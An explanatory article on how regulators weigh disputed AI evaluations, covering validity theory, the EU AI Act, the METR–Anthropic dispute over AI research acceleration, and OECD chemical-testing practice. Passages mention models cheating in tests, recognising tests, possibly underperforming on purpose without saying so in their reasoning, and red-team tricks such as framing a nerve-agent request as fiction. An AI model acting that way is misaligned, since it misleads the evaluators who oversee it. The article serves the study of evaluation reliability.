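# How regulators handle scientific disagreement about whether AI evaluations are valid

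## What is a valid AI evaluation, and why does the law depend on it?

An AI evaluation is a test or study of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or causes when people use it. Developers have long used evaluations to compare models and to find faults before release. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, now also requires companies to evaluate their most capable models, and the results affect whether a company may release a model and what safeguards it must add. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers now analyse the properties of their systems mainly through evaluations, and that both the EU's Code of Practice (a voluntary text on how to comply with the Act) and guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, encourage this.

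Experts still disagree about what many of these tests measure, but regulators have to act on the results anyway, so they need to know what conclusions a result can support and what the relevant legal text requires of it.

### Kinds of evaluation

The simplest evaluation is a question set, or benchmark, in which answers to fixed questions are scored against an answer key. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers practical problems in virology. Question sets are cheap and easy to repeat, which is one reason they dominate published results.

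In an agent task, the model must use tools to achieve a given goal. SWE-bench, a well-known collection of such tasks, requires the model to fix real bugs reported on the software-sharing site GitHub. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, approve of SWE-bench because people do this work every day. They also warn that an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average score is high.

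Red-teaming means attacking a model to find weaknesses in its safeguards. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, a tester might present the request as a scene in a novel or break it into harmless-looking pieces. One successful attack shows that the safeguard can fail, but a series of failed attacks is much weaker evidence that it works, because the next tester may think of a different approach.

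An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of the day. Over eight weeks, the participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions on five laboratory tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with the models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them.

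### Validity belongs to the conclusion

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion that someone draws from a test result for a stated purpose. Specialists in educational and psychological testing consider the question "Is this test valid?" badly put, because the same score can support one conclusion and fail to support another. The American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint handbook last revised in 2014, rejects the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test".

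*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives an example from hiring. A program accurately predicts how long employees will stay in a job. An employer takes a short predicted stay as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. But people also leave because of working conditions or a better offer elsewhere, so the forecast does not measure diligence. The employer would need to justify the rejection separately.

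Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, express the same idea as a formula for machine-learning benchmarks, M ∧ A → I, which means that the measurement M and assumptions A together imply the conclusion I. The most modest conclusion is that the model would do about as well on new questions of the same sort. The average error on n test items, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), estimates the expected error, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where f is the model, x a question, y the right answer and ℓ a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. Even this step normally requires enough test items, drawn at random from one population and independent of the model, and a claim about "skill in virology" requires a good deal more.

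Some philosophers treat validity as a feature of the instrument, for instance by requiring that the property being measured cause the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider this view compatible with the argument-based account, which they use because they want to know which inferences a score justifies. Their procedure is to state the intended conclusion, list the conditions it needs, collect evidence for and against each, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

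### What can go wrong with a result

Construct validity concerns whether a test measures the property it is named after. A test can fall short by covering only part of that property, or by rewarding something else, such as fluent and lengthy prose. The scoring rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives its highest grade only to evaluations that distinguish the target property from similar ones. For example, a test for strategic deception should not also measure sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Under the rubric, researchers should also address more mundane explanations of a result, such as memorisation.

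A result is internally valid if it is accurate in the test setting and free of errors of method. A common problem with question sets is that public questions get into training data. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) notes that this makes the scores hard to interpret. El Filali and Bedar describe agent tasks whose instructions omit a file path that the grading program expects, so the test measures guesswork. In an uplift study, the control group may quietly use AI. Hong and colleagues blocked the models on the control group's computers and network, but four of the 76 people in that group still reported occasional use. Excluding them changed no conclusion.

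Small numbers can also undermine a result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats this problem separately, under statistical conclusion validity. Only nine people in the whole laboratory trial finished the core tasks, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that the models had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with the models cutting completion by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

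A test result has external validity if it predicts a model's behaviour outside the test setting, such as with other users, other tasks or a later version of the model. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers used the original method to rebuild the test set for ImageNet, a benchmark for sorting photographs. The researchers found that models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, though the ranking of the models stayed the same. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, language models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use.

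Reproducibility means that others get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. This is difficult in practice for AI because companies keep many models closed and update them often, so outsiders depend on records of prompts, settings and model versions. *Principles and Guidelines* cites research in the social and behavioural sciences in which about half of published claims held up on new data, and only about a third of reanalyses closely matched the original results. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that a leading machine-learning conference require authors to state what material is available, to whom and under what constraints, and to limit their claims accordingly. Reproducibility is not sufficient for validity, because a model trained on leaked test questions will get the same inflated score every time.

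Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability with tools, prompts, computing time or further training. It matters most when a model does badly, because a low score may reflect a weak model or a weak attempt to use it. In the laboratory trial, participants obtained usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but struggled with molecular cloning, where the models frequently produced wrong genetic sequences. That struggle is evidence of how much those models helped novices in the summer of 2025, but the trial may well understate what the models could have done when used by experts.

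### From a score to a legal consequence

Results on the Virology Capabilities Test can be traced from a score to a legal duty. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with access to AI models reached a mean score of 0.277 on the test, compared with 0.051 for novices with only the internet. If the questions had leaked or the control group broke the rules, the comparison would lack internal validity and the figures would be weak evidence. A regulator will also want to know whether the result is reproducible, meaning that another laboratory would find the same gap.

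If the figures are sound, the next step is to claim a capability, namely that these models help novices solve practical problems in virology. That claim depends on construct validity. Hong and colleagues point out that the test's designers meant it to cover factual knowledge and short tasks in a structured digital setting, and that it leaves out the manual skill that laboratory work requires. If the score had been low, elicitation would have mattered just as much, because a regulator would need to know how hard the testers had tried to draw out the models' abilities.

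The next claim, about risk, is that the models make it more likely that a novice could produce a dangerous virus. This claim depends mostly on external validity. Across all the question sets in the novice study, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. In the laboratory trial, which also appeared in February 2026, access produced no detectable rise in completed work. The two studies used different tasks, so they do not contradict each other. The laboratory trial may also have missed a moderate benefit. Pooling all its tasks after the fact gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement, with a credible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Still, the quiz scores alone were not enough evidence to infer success in the laboratory. A full risk claim also needs facts that neither study supplies, such as how many people would try and whether they could get the materials.

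The last step attaches a legal consequence. Under the Code of Practice, according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the company estimates the probability and severity of each risk and compares the estimate with acceptance criteria it wrote beforehand. If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again, and it releases the model only once every risk is acceptable. Freiesleben and Zezulka set separate conditions for such decisions, including that the decision rule reflect what people value. No experiment can establish how much risk is acceptable, so someone has to choose, and under the Code the company does so first.

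Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a comparison from the testing theorist Michael Kane, who likens such an argument to a bridge that can collapse if one span fails. Their ImageNet case suggests which step in the argument may be weak for regulators. The evidence supported rankings of models much better than absolute levels of performance, yet a legal threshold usually depends on an absolute level, namely whether a particular model can do a particular dangerous thing.

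### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025, covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable general models. *Chapter V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant chapter, contains the main test for whether a model belongs in this category. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A company can calculate that figure without evaluating the model, so the Act avoids most arguments about validity until after a model has been classified.

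*Article 55*, reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, requires companies to evaluate these models under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing (red-teaming). The article names no other kind of test, sets no pass mark, and does not explain what makes a protocol standardised. In a young field, the demand for standardised protocols can also conflict with the demand for state-of-the-art ones, because a protocol becomes standard only after people have agreed on it, and by then newer methods may exist.

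El Filali and Bedar interpret the law's lack of detailed testing rules as deliberate. In their view, such rules would soon be obsolete, so the law sets the obligation and leaves companies to work out what it means technically. They find a similar approach in the United States, where NIST's risk framework calls for documented test sets and metrics but doesn't prescribe how much evaluation is enough. Mukundan and colleagues note that NIST's accompanying playbook distinguishes construct, internal and external validity, but the playbook is voluntary. The EU's Code of Practice has its own definitions.

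The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an independent guide to the changes, reports that the amendments did not roll back anything already in force, which would leave the Article 55 duty in place.

### How binding each legal text is

Since the statute is so brief, much depends on the texts beneath it, and these differ greatly in force.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Force |
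|---|---|---|
| Statute (here, the AI Act) | European Parliament and Council | Binding law |
| Implementing act | European Commission, where the statute allows | Binding detail on how to apply the statute |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Voluntary, but those who follow it enjoy a legal presumption of compliance |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, with companies and others taking part | Voluntary; companies may rely on it to demonstrate compliance |
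| Guidance | European Commission | Not binding; explains how the Commission reads the law |

The 2026 amendments show the difference between two of these. The Act had required the Commission to adopt a binding implementing act with a template for monitoring high-risk AI systems after sale. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission must now instead issue guidance that includes a template, by 2 September 2027. Companies still have to monitor their systems, but the template will not be binding.

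Under Article 55, only harmonised standards give companies a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the standard complies with the Act, as far as the standard covers the duty in question. CSET wrote in July 2025 that the Code also offers this presumption, but Article 55 does not extend it to codes. Companies may rely on a code to help show compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but the regulator is not required to presume that they comply. A company that uses neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Companies still have a duty to evaluate whichever route they take.

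### A decision by a date

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that a company must evaluate a model, using its own testers or independent ones, before first placing it on the EU market, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the criteria for systemic risk.

Research does not follow a fixed timetable, so governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": if they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave the public exposed. Several companies faced a version of this dilemma in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards, without settling the scientific question.

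The laboratory trial shows how far research can lag behind model releases. Its last session took place on 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared on 18 February 2026. A company with a model ready in September 2025 had to decide whether to release it without the results. By March 2026 a company would have had them, but they covered earlier models and were consistent with either a moderate benefit or none. Researchers can respond by planning a larger trial, but a regulator reviewing either release has to accept or reject the company's assessment on the evidence available.

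## What do experts disagree about?

A regulator deciding whether to accept a company's assessment will often get conflicting advice, and how to resolve the conflict depends on what it is about. Experts may disagree about whether the measurement is correct, whether the test measures the property it is named for, whether the result holds outside the test, or how much risk is acceptable.

More data can settle most disputes about measurement, because testers can add tasks, regrade answers or run the test again. Disputes about whether results carry over beyond the test are also factual, but the evidence has to come from outside the test, and collecting it can be slow, expensive or unethical. Data help less when experts disagree about whether a test measures the property it is named after, because they first have to agree on what a word like "deception" covers. When they disagree about how much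 risk is acceptable, data can only show the downsides of each choice.

### A model that passes 62 of 100 tasks

Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that can pass 70% of a certain kind of task. Its testers give a new model 100 of these tasks, and it passes 62. If the tasks are independent and come from one population, the 95% interval for the true pass rate is about 52% to 71%. The testers admit that they had only a few days and basic tools, and that a better attempt might have raised the score by ten percentage points.

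An auditor concludes that the model is below the threshold. The company fixed a procedure in advance, followed it and measured a pass rate of 62%. A model with a true pass rate of 70% would score 62% or lower only about one time in twenty.

A statistician considers the question open. She thinks the company has to show that the model lacks the ability, and that it has not done so because the interval still includes 70%.

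A security specialist concludes that the model exceeds the threshold. He wants to know what a determined attacker could get out of it, so he adds the ten points, which gives an estimate of 72% and an interval of roughly 62% to 81%.

The auditor, the statistician and the security specialist are assessing different things, and none of them has made an error. The auditor describes how the model performed under the agreed procedure, the statistician describes what the test can rule out, and the security specialist estimates what the model could do with more skilled users.

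If the testers ran 1,000 tasks and the model again passed 62%, the interval would shrink to about 59% to 65%, and the statistician would side with the auditor. The security specialist would still disagree, because his corrected interval would be about 69% to 75%. Someone would have to repeat the tasks with better tools to test his assumption. If those tools raised the pass rate by two points, he would have to agree with the auditor too.

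Experts who agree on the numbers might still disagree about what to do. An analyst who starts with no view of the pass rate (a uniform prior) would put the chance that it exceeds 70% at about 4%, before any correction for weak elicitation. At that probability, safeguards are worthwhile if missing a dangerous model would be more than about 24 times as bad as burdening a harmless one. One expert may think it 100 times as bad and another only 10 times, and they will not learn who is right from further testing. All of these experts also assume that the tasks measure a dangerous ability and that the danger begins near 70%.

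### Whether the measurement is right

Some measurement disputes arise from plain faults in the tasks or the grading. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a study that examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found flawed tasks in seven, flawed scoring in seven and gaps in reporting in all ten. In one case, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Benchmark designers can fix faults like these once someone finds them.

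Two graders who each pass 90% of answers will agree 82% of the time by chance alone, so researchers use statistics that correct for chance agreement. Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no such statistic. Including papers that used an unsuitable or incomplete statistic raises the share to about 80%, though estimates from the four raters (Caban and three language models) ranged from 61% to 84%. Caban chose the papers to cover the main ways evaluations fail, and some categories consist of known failures, so these proportions are a poor guide to the whole field.

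Caban proposes a formula for how faults in an evaluation compound, V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃, where the factors are the validity of the tasks, of the simulated users or surroundings, and of the grading. An evaluation that loses 30%, 20% and 25% at these stages keeps at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42 of its validity. Caban calls this a conceptual bound, does not claim to have proved it, and could not quantify the grading factor for any of the five benchmark set-ups examined. The formula is useful as a warning that small faults add up, but a regulator could not use it to discount a score, partly because faults can offset each other. For instance, a broken task that agents can pass by doing nothing raises the score, while weak elicitation lowers it.

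Evaluations are also in doubt because models can become too capable for existing tests to measure precisely. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task (in hours of a human expert's time) that the model completes about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had guessed how long a human would need. Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, exceeded 16 hours, and according to The Decoder, METR does not give precise estimates above that point. Longer tasks would solve this problem, but METR has to build them first, and there may be a stronger model to measure by then.

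The size of the elicitation gap is harder to estimate. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain several ways restricted access can hide an ability. When outside testers use the public version of a model, its safeguards may make it refuse tasks it could do. Query limits can leave testers with too few results for a firm conclusion. Testers who cannot retrain the model or look at its internal workings may miss abilities that would appear after modest further training. They may also have too little time. Custom tests take weeks to design and debug, but the evaluator Apollo and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

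Restricted access can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because testers have less chance to rerun a surprising result. Charnock and colleagues identify these mechanisms but do not estimate how many points they add or subtract. The security specialist's figure of ten points would therefore be a guess until somebody repeated the test with better access. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

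Evaluators sometimes rely on the company for evidence they cannot produce themselves. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model, including its written reasoning, for 10 business days. It based its view mainly on information from Anthropic, such as scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. This was far more evidence than METR could have produced in that time, but it came mostly from the company under review.

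### Whether the test measures the property in its name

Caban cites an analysis that matched 194,955 benchmark questions to the model capabilities of concern under the EU AI Act. Of the questions relevant to the Act, 61.6% concerned models' tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. None covered evading human oversight, self-replication or the autonomous development of AI. A company could therefore publish excellent results on every public benchmark in the collection without providing any evidence about loss of control.

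Private tests, such as METR's research tasks, fill part of this gap. Any such mapping also depends on judgement, because two experts could assign the same question to different capabilities. But a count of zero among nearly 200,000 questions is hard to explain by those differences alone.

Similar gaps appear in what researchers choose to study. Caban also cites a systematic review of 84 academic and industry papers on AI agents, in which 83% of the papers measured technical performance, 30% measured anything centred on users, and only 15% did both. Most of the papers therefore measured capability if a "capable agent" is one that completes a task in a sandbox, but few did if it is one that makes its users more productive. A larger sample of the same tests would still not measure productivity.

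Researchers can gather evidence that an evaluation measures the property it is named after by checking whether its scores correlate with related measures but not with unrelated ones, and whether they predict an outcome that everybody accepts as a genuine instance of that property. There are plenty of such outcomes for coding but none yet for loss of control, so experts have to argue about definitions and proxies.

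### Whether the result carries over

Many agent tests use a language model to play the customer, because paying people to talk to an agent thousands of times would cost too much. Caban describes an experiment that compared simulated customers with real participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on a set of retail tasks. The agents' success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. A nine-point increase would raise the score of the model in the worked example from 62% to 71%.

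Experts disagree about the biology evidence in the same way. Some think the contrast between the novice study and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that question sets exaggerate the danger. Others think the trial understates the danger, because an experienced biologist with a later model might benefit much more.

A larger trial could settle part of this disagreement. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the control group's completion rate of about 6.6% at the usual significance level. Such a trial would show whether the tested models helped people like the participants, but experts would still have to judge whether the result holds for newer models and for people with more training. The trial also could not ethically have participants make a real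 pandemic virus.

Experts also disagree about models that recognise when they are being tested. Such a model might behave better than it otherwise would, and it might also underperform on purpose, which would lead testers to underrate its ability. Evaluators have tried to check for this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of such reasoning helped METR conclude that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The review also revealed many cases of the model cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR further confidence in its results.

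That evidence is useful as long as models write down what they are doing. A model that deliberately underperformed without mentioning it might pass the same review, and experts differ on how likely this is. To resolve the question, researchers would need records of how models behave in real use, or reliable methods for inspecting their internal workings. More tests of the same sort will not resolve it, because a model could recognise those as tests too.

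### How much risk is acceptable

Technical choices often involve unstated disagreements about values. Caban recommends minimum levels of agreement between graders, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 where a score determines whether a company may release a model. Stricter minimums make sense for higher-stakes decisions, but the figure of 0.80 is a judgment about how much grading error is tolerable in a release decision, not an experimental result.

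Outside access also involves a trade-off. Testers with deep access are less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but they could leak trade secrets or details of a model's safeguards, and supervising them takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think the benefits may well outweigh the drawbacks, partly because companies often commission outside assessments that no law requires. This is a weak argument for deep access, since those assessments have mostly involved limited access. Better data on leaks and missed abilities would inform the choice, but people who worry more about theft than about missed dangers could still reasonably prefer to give testers less access.

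### The case for using imperfect evaluations

Caban rejects the conclusion that agent evaluations are worthless, and there is good evidence for using them despite their faults. The Decoder reports that METR believes its existing tasks could still identify a model far more capable than the best public ones, even though they no longer give precise figures.

Rough measurements have also led experts to correct their forecasts. In January 2026, when the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have one of about 24 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours. The interval around that estimate was enormous, but even its lower end was slightly above the previous model's central estimate. By early March, Cotra considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

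Evaluators can also combine a weak test with other evidence. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it could not set an upper limit on the model's ability. The results were consistent with the model being roughly on the existing trend, and a small amount of information from Anthropic supported this. METR also saw the model misread subtle instructions and make poor choices in an open-ended research task. It concluded that Mythos 5 could probably not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

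This defence works best when a model is far from the threshold. A rough test can separate a model that passes 20% of tasks from one that passes 90%, but it is little help when a model passes 62% and the threshold is 70%.

### METR and Anthropic on the speed of AI research

In 2026 METR and Anthropic had to interpret an estimate that fell almost exactly on a threshold. Anthropic's own safety rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), include a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic can meet it in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic does not think such a model is close.

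The other way is for progress to double in speed, so that models improve as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline rate. The baseline includes both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. The policy applies if Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" all this.

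The two organisations had already disagreed about Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published.

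Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because models had become too capable for its best task-based tests. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two.

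In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not, as Zinner notes, so the two sides were closer on the facts than the public argument suggested. METR's complaint was largely about the wording. It calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97, which is literally "less than a factor of 2", but a reader could easily have taken that phrase to mean 1.3.

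METR had meanwhile carried out a broader study at Anthropic's invitation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

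The published estimate uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested the index might have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

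Access to internal models changed the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once it included recent internal models. Someone with only the released models might have seen a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

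In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind that guess because Anthropic redacted it. METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, so full publication might have narrowed the dispute without ending it.

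People who accept the estimate can still mean different things by a speed-up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa, a METR researcher, used the figure to model how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become, and noted that others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion. If an engineer used to spend half the week coding and nothing could speed up the other half, instant coding would only double the output. An eightfold rise means either that the other work got faster too or that much of the extra code adds little.

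Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, instead infers researchers' productivity from the pace of progress. Training compute is not growing faster than before, so for overall progress to double, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must have become about four to nine times (2² to 3²) as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

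The answer is sensitive to the assumption of equal importance. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the same improvement in algorithms would require researchers to be only about 2.7 to 4.8 times as productive. Anthropic's policy avoids this problem by defining the threshold in terms of progress in models, which it states is different from doubling researchers' productivity. But the policy concerns progress in general, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so experts still have to judge whether the estimate represents progress in general. Cotra, who gave a personal view and had not seen the redacted material, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

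Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock-market listing. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in a safety document for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think the model met the threshold, but that it was uncertain. Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because the declaration is about where the company's research is heading and the earlier assessment is about a single model.

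A company that acts on a forecast can decide sooner than one that waits for benchmark scores, which show a faster pace only after the research behind the models is finished. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it noticed one such acceleration only after it had happened. But a forecast is much harder for outsiders to examine than a measured figure like 1.97. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw forecasts for a future model during its eleven weeks at the company but could not publish them.

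## How do chemical regulators decide which studies to trust?

METR and Anthropic had to argue about the method and the result at the same time, because nobody had agreed beforehand how to measure the pace of AI research. Chemical regulators try to keep the two arguments separate. By the time a company tests a pesticide or an industrial chemical, governments have usually agreed on a test method and on the records a laboratory must keep. Assessors then grade the finished study, weigh it together with other studies of the same chemical, and fill the remaining gaps with assumptions fixed in advance. Critics have faulted nearly every stage, but the procedure usually makes it clear which stage a dispute is about.

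### Validating the test method

Many of the methods come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its Test Guidelines are more than 160 agreed methods for finding out, for example, whether a chemical corrodes skin or stops water fleas from reproducing.

The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance of New or Updated Test Methods* (2005) defines validation as establishing that a test is reliable and relevant for a specific purpose. A test is reliable if laboratories that follow the same protocol get consistent results, both over time and with one another. It is relevant if it correctly measures or predicts the biological effect of interest and is useful for the stated purpose. Reliability corresponds to what AI researchers call reproducibility, and relevance covers much of construct and external validity.

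Experts at an OECD workshop in Sweden in 1996 agreed on eight principles for validating new tests, known as the "Solna principles". For example, a laboratory might develop a test on cultured cells to replace an animal test for skin corrosion. Under the principles, the developers first explain why regulators need the test and how the quantity it measures relates to injury in living skin. They publish a protocol detailed enough for another laboratory to follow, including the rule for deciding from a reading whether a chemical is corrosive. Several laboratories then test the same reference chemicals, preferably under code numbers so that the technicians do not know which ones are expected to be corrosive. Finally, independent reviewers examine the full data.

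The reference chemicals matter most because scientists already know their effects. If the cell test flags 18 of 20 known corrosives and 4 of 20 harmless substances, regulators can estimate both error rates before anyone uses the test on a new chemical. AI evaluators have no such reference cases for loss of control.

Chemical regulators do not hold every method to this standard. The OECD acknowledges that they accept many long-established tests that were never formally validated by present-day criteria, and that such tests make up most of the Test Guidelines. Some of these older tests are now the reference against which new ones are judged. A cell test that predicted human injury better than the old animal test could therefore look worse in a validation study because it disagreed with the animal test. The Solna principles partly protect against this by also requiring a comparison with what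 is known about the species of concern.

The OECD began drafting its guidance on how to validate tests in 1998 and did not publish it until August 2005. At a workshop in Berlin in 2004, experts still could not agree on how far rules for interpreting data should apply to different kinds of test. The OECD is now revising the guidance to include "defined approaches", which combine the results of several tests by a fixed rule. ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, a conference programme from a European society for laboratory toxicology, gives 2027 as the expected completion date. Individual methods change faster than the guidance. In July 2026, the OECD added a cell test for genetic damage and another for chemicals that act on a hormone receptor, according to ICAPO (2026), a coalition of animal-protection groups.

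### Good Laboratory Practice

A validated method does not make a study reliable if the laboratory invents its results. In the early 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago, was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. It carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35% to 40% of all tests in the country's private laboratories (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023, *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It*). Animal caretakers reported that staff replaced dead rats with live ones without recording it. A laboratory assistant testified that his supervisor made up body weights "out of his head" for periods when nobody had weighed the animals.

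In 1983 a court convicted three men of fraud, including that supervisor, who had by then returned to his former employer, the chemical company Monsanto. Rosner and Markowitz have been expert witnesses in lawsuits against Monsanto, so their account of the company's motives deserves some caution, but the convictions do not depend on it. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2008) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told 235 companies to re-examine more than 4,000 of the laboratory's tests, and that the fraud cast doubt on 15% of the pesticides approved in the United States.

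The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded in 1978 with its Good Laboratory Practice rules, and the OECD adopted its own version of these principles in 1981. The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981), which contains their 1997 revision, describes them as a quality system for how laboratories plan, perform, monitor, record, archive and report studies. A named study director is responsible for the whole study. The laboratory writes a plan in advance and distinguishes deliberate amendments from unintended deviations. It keeps the raw data, and quality-assurance staff independent of the study check compliance.

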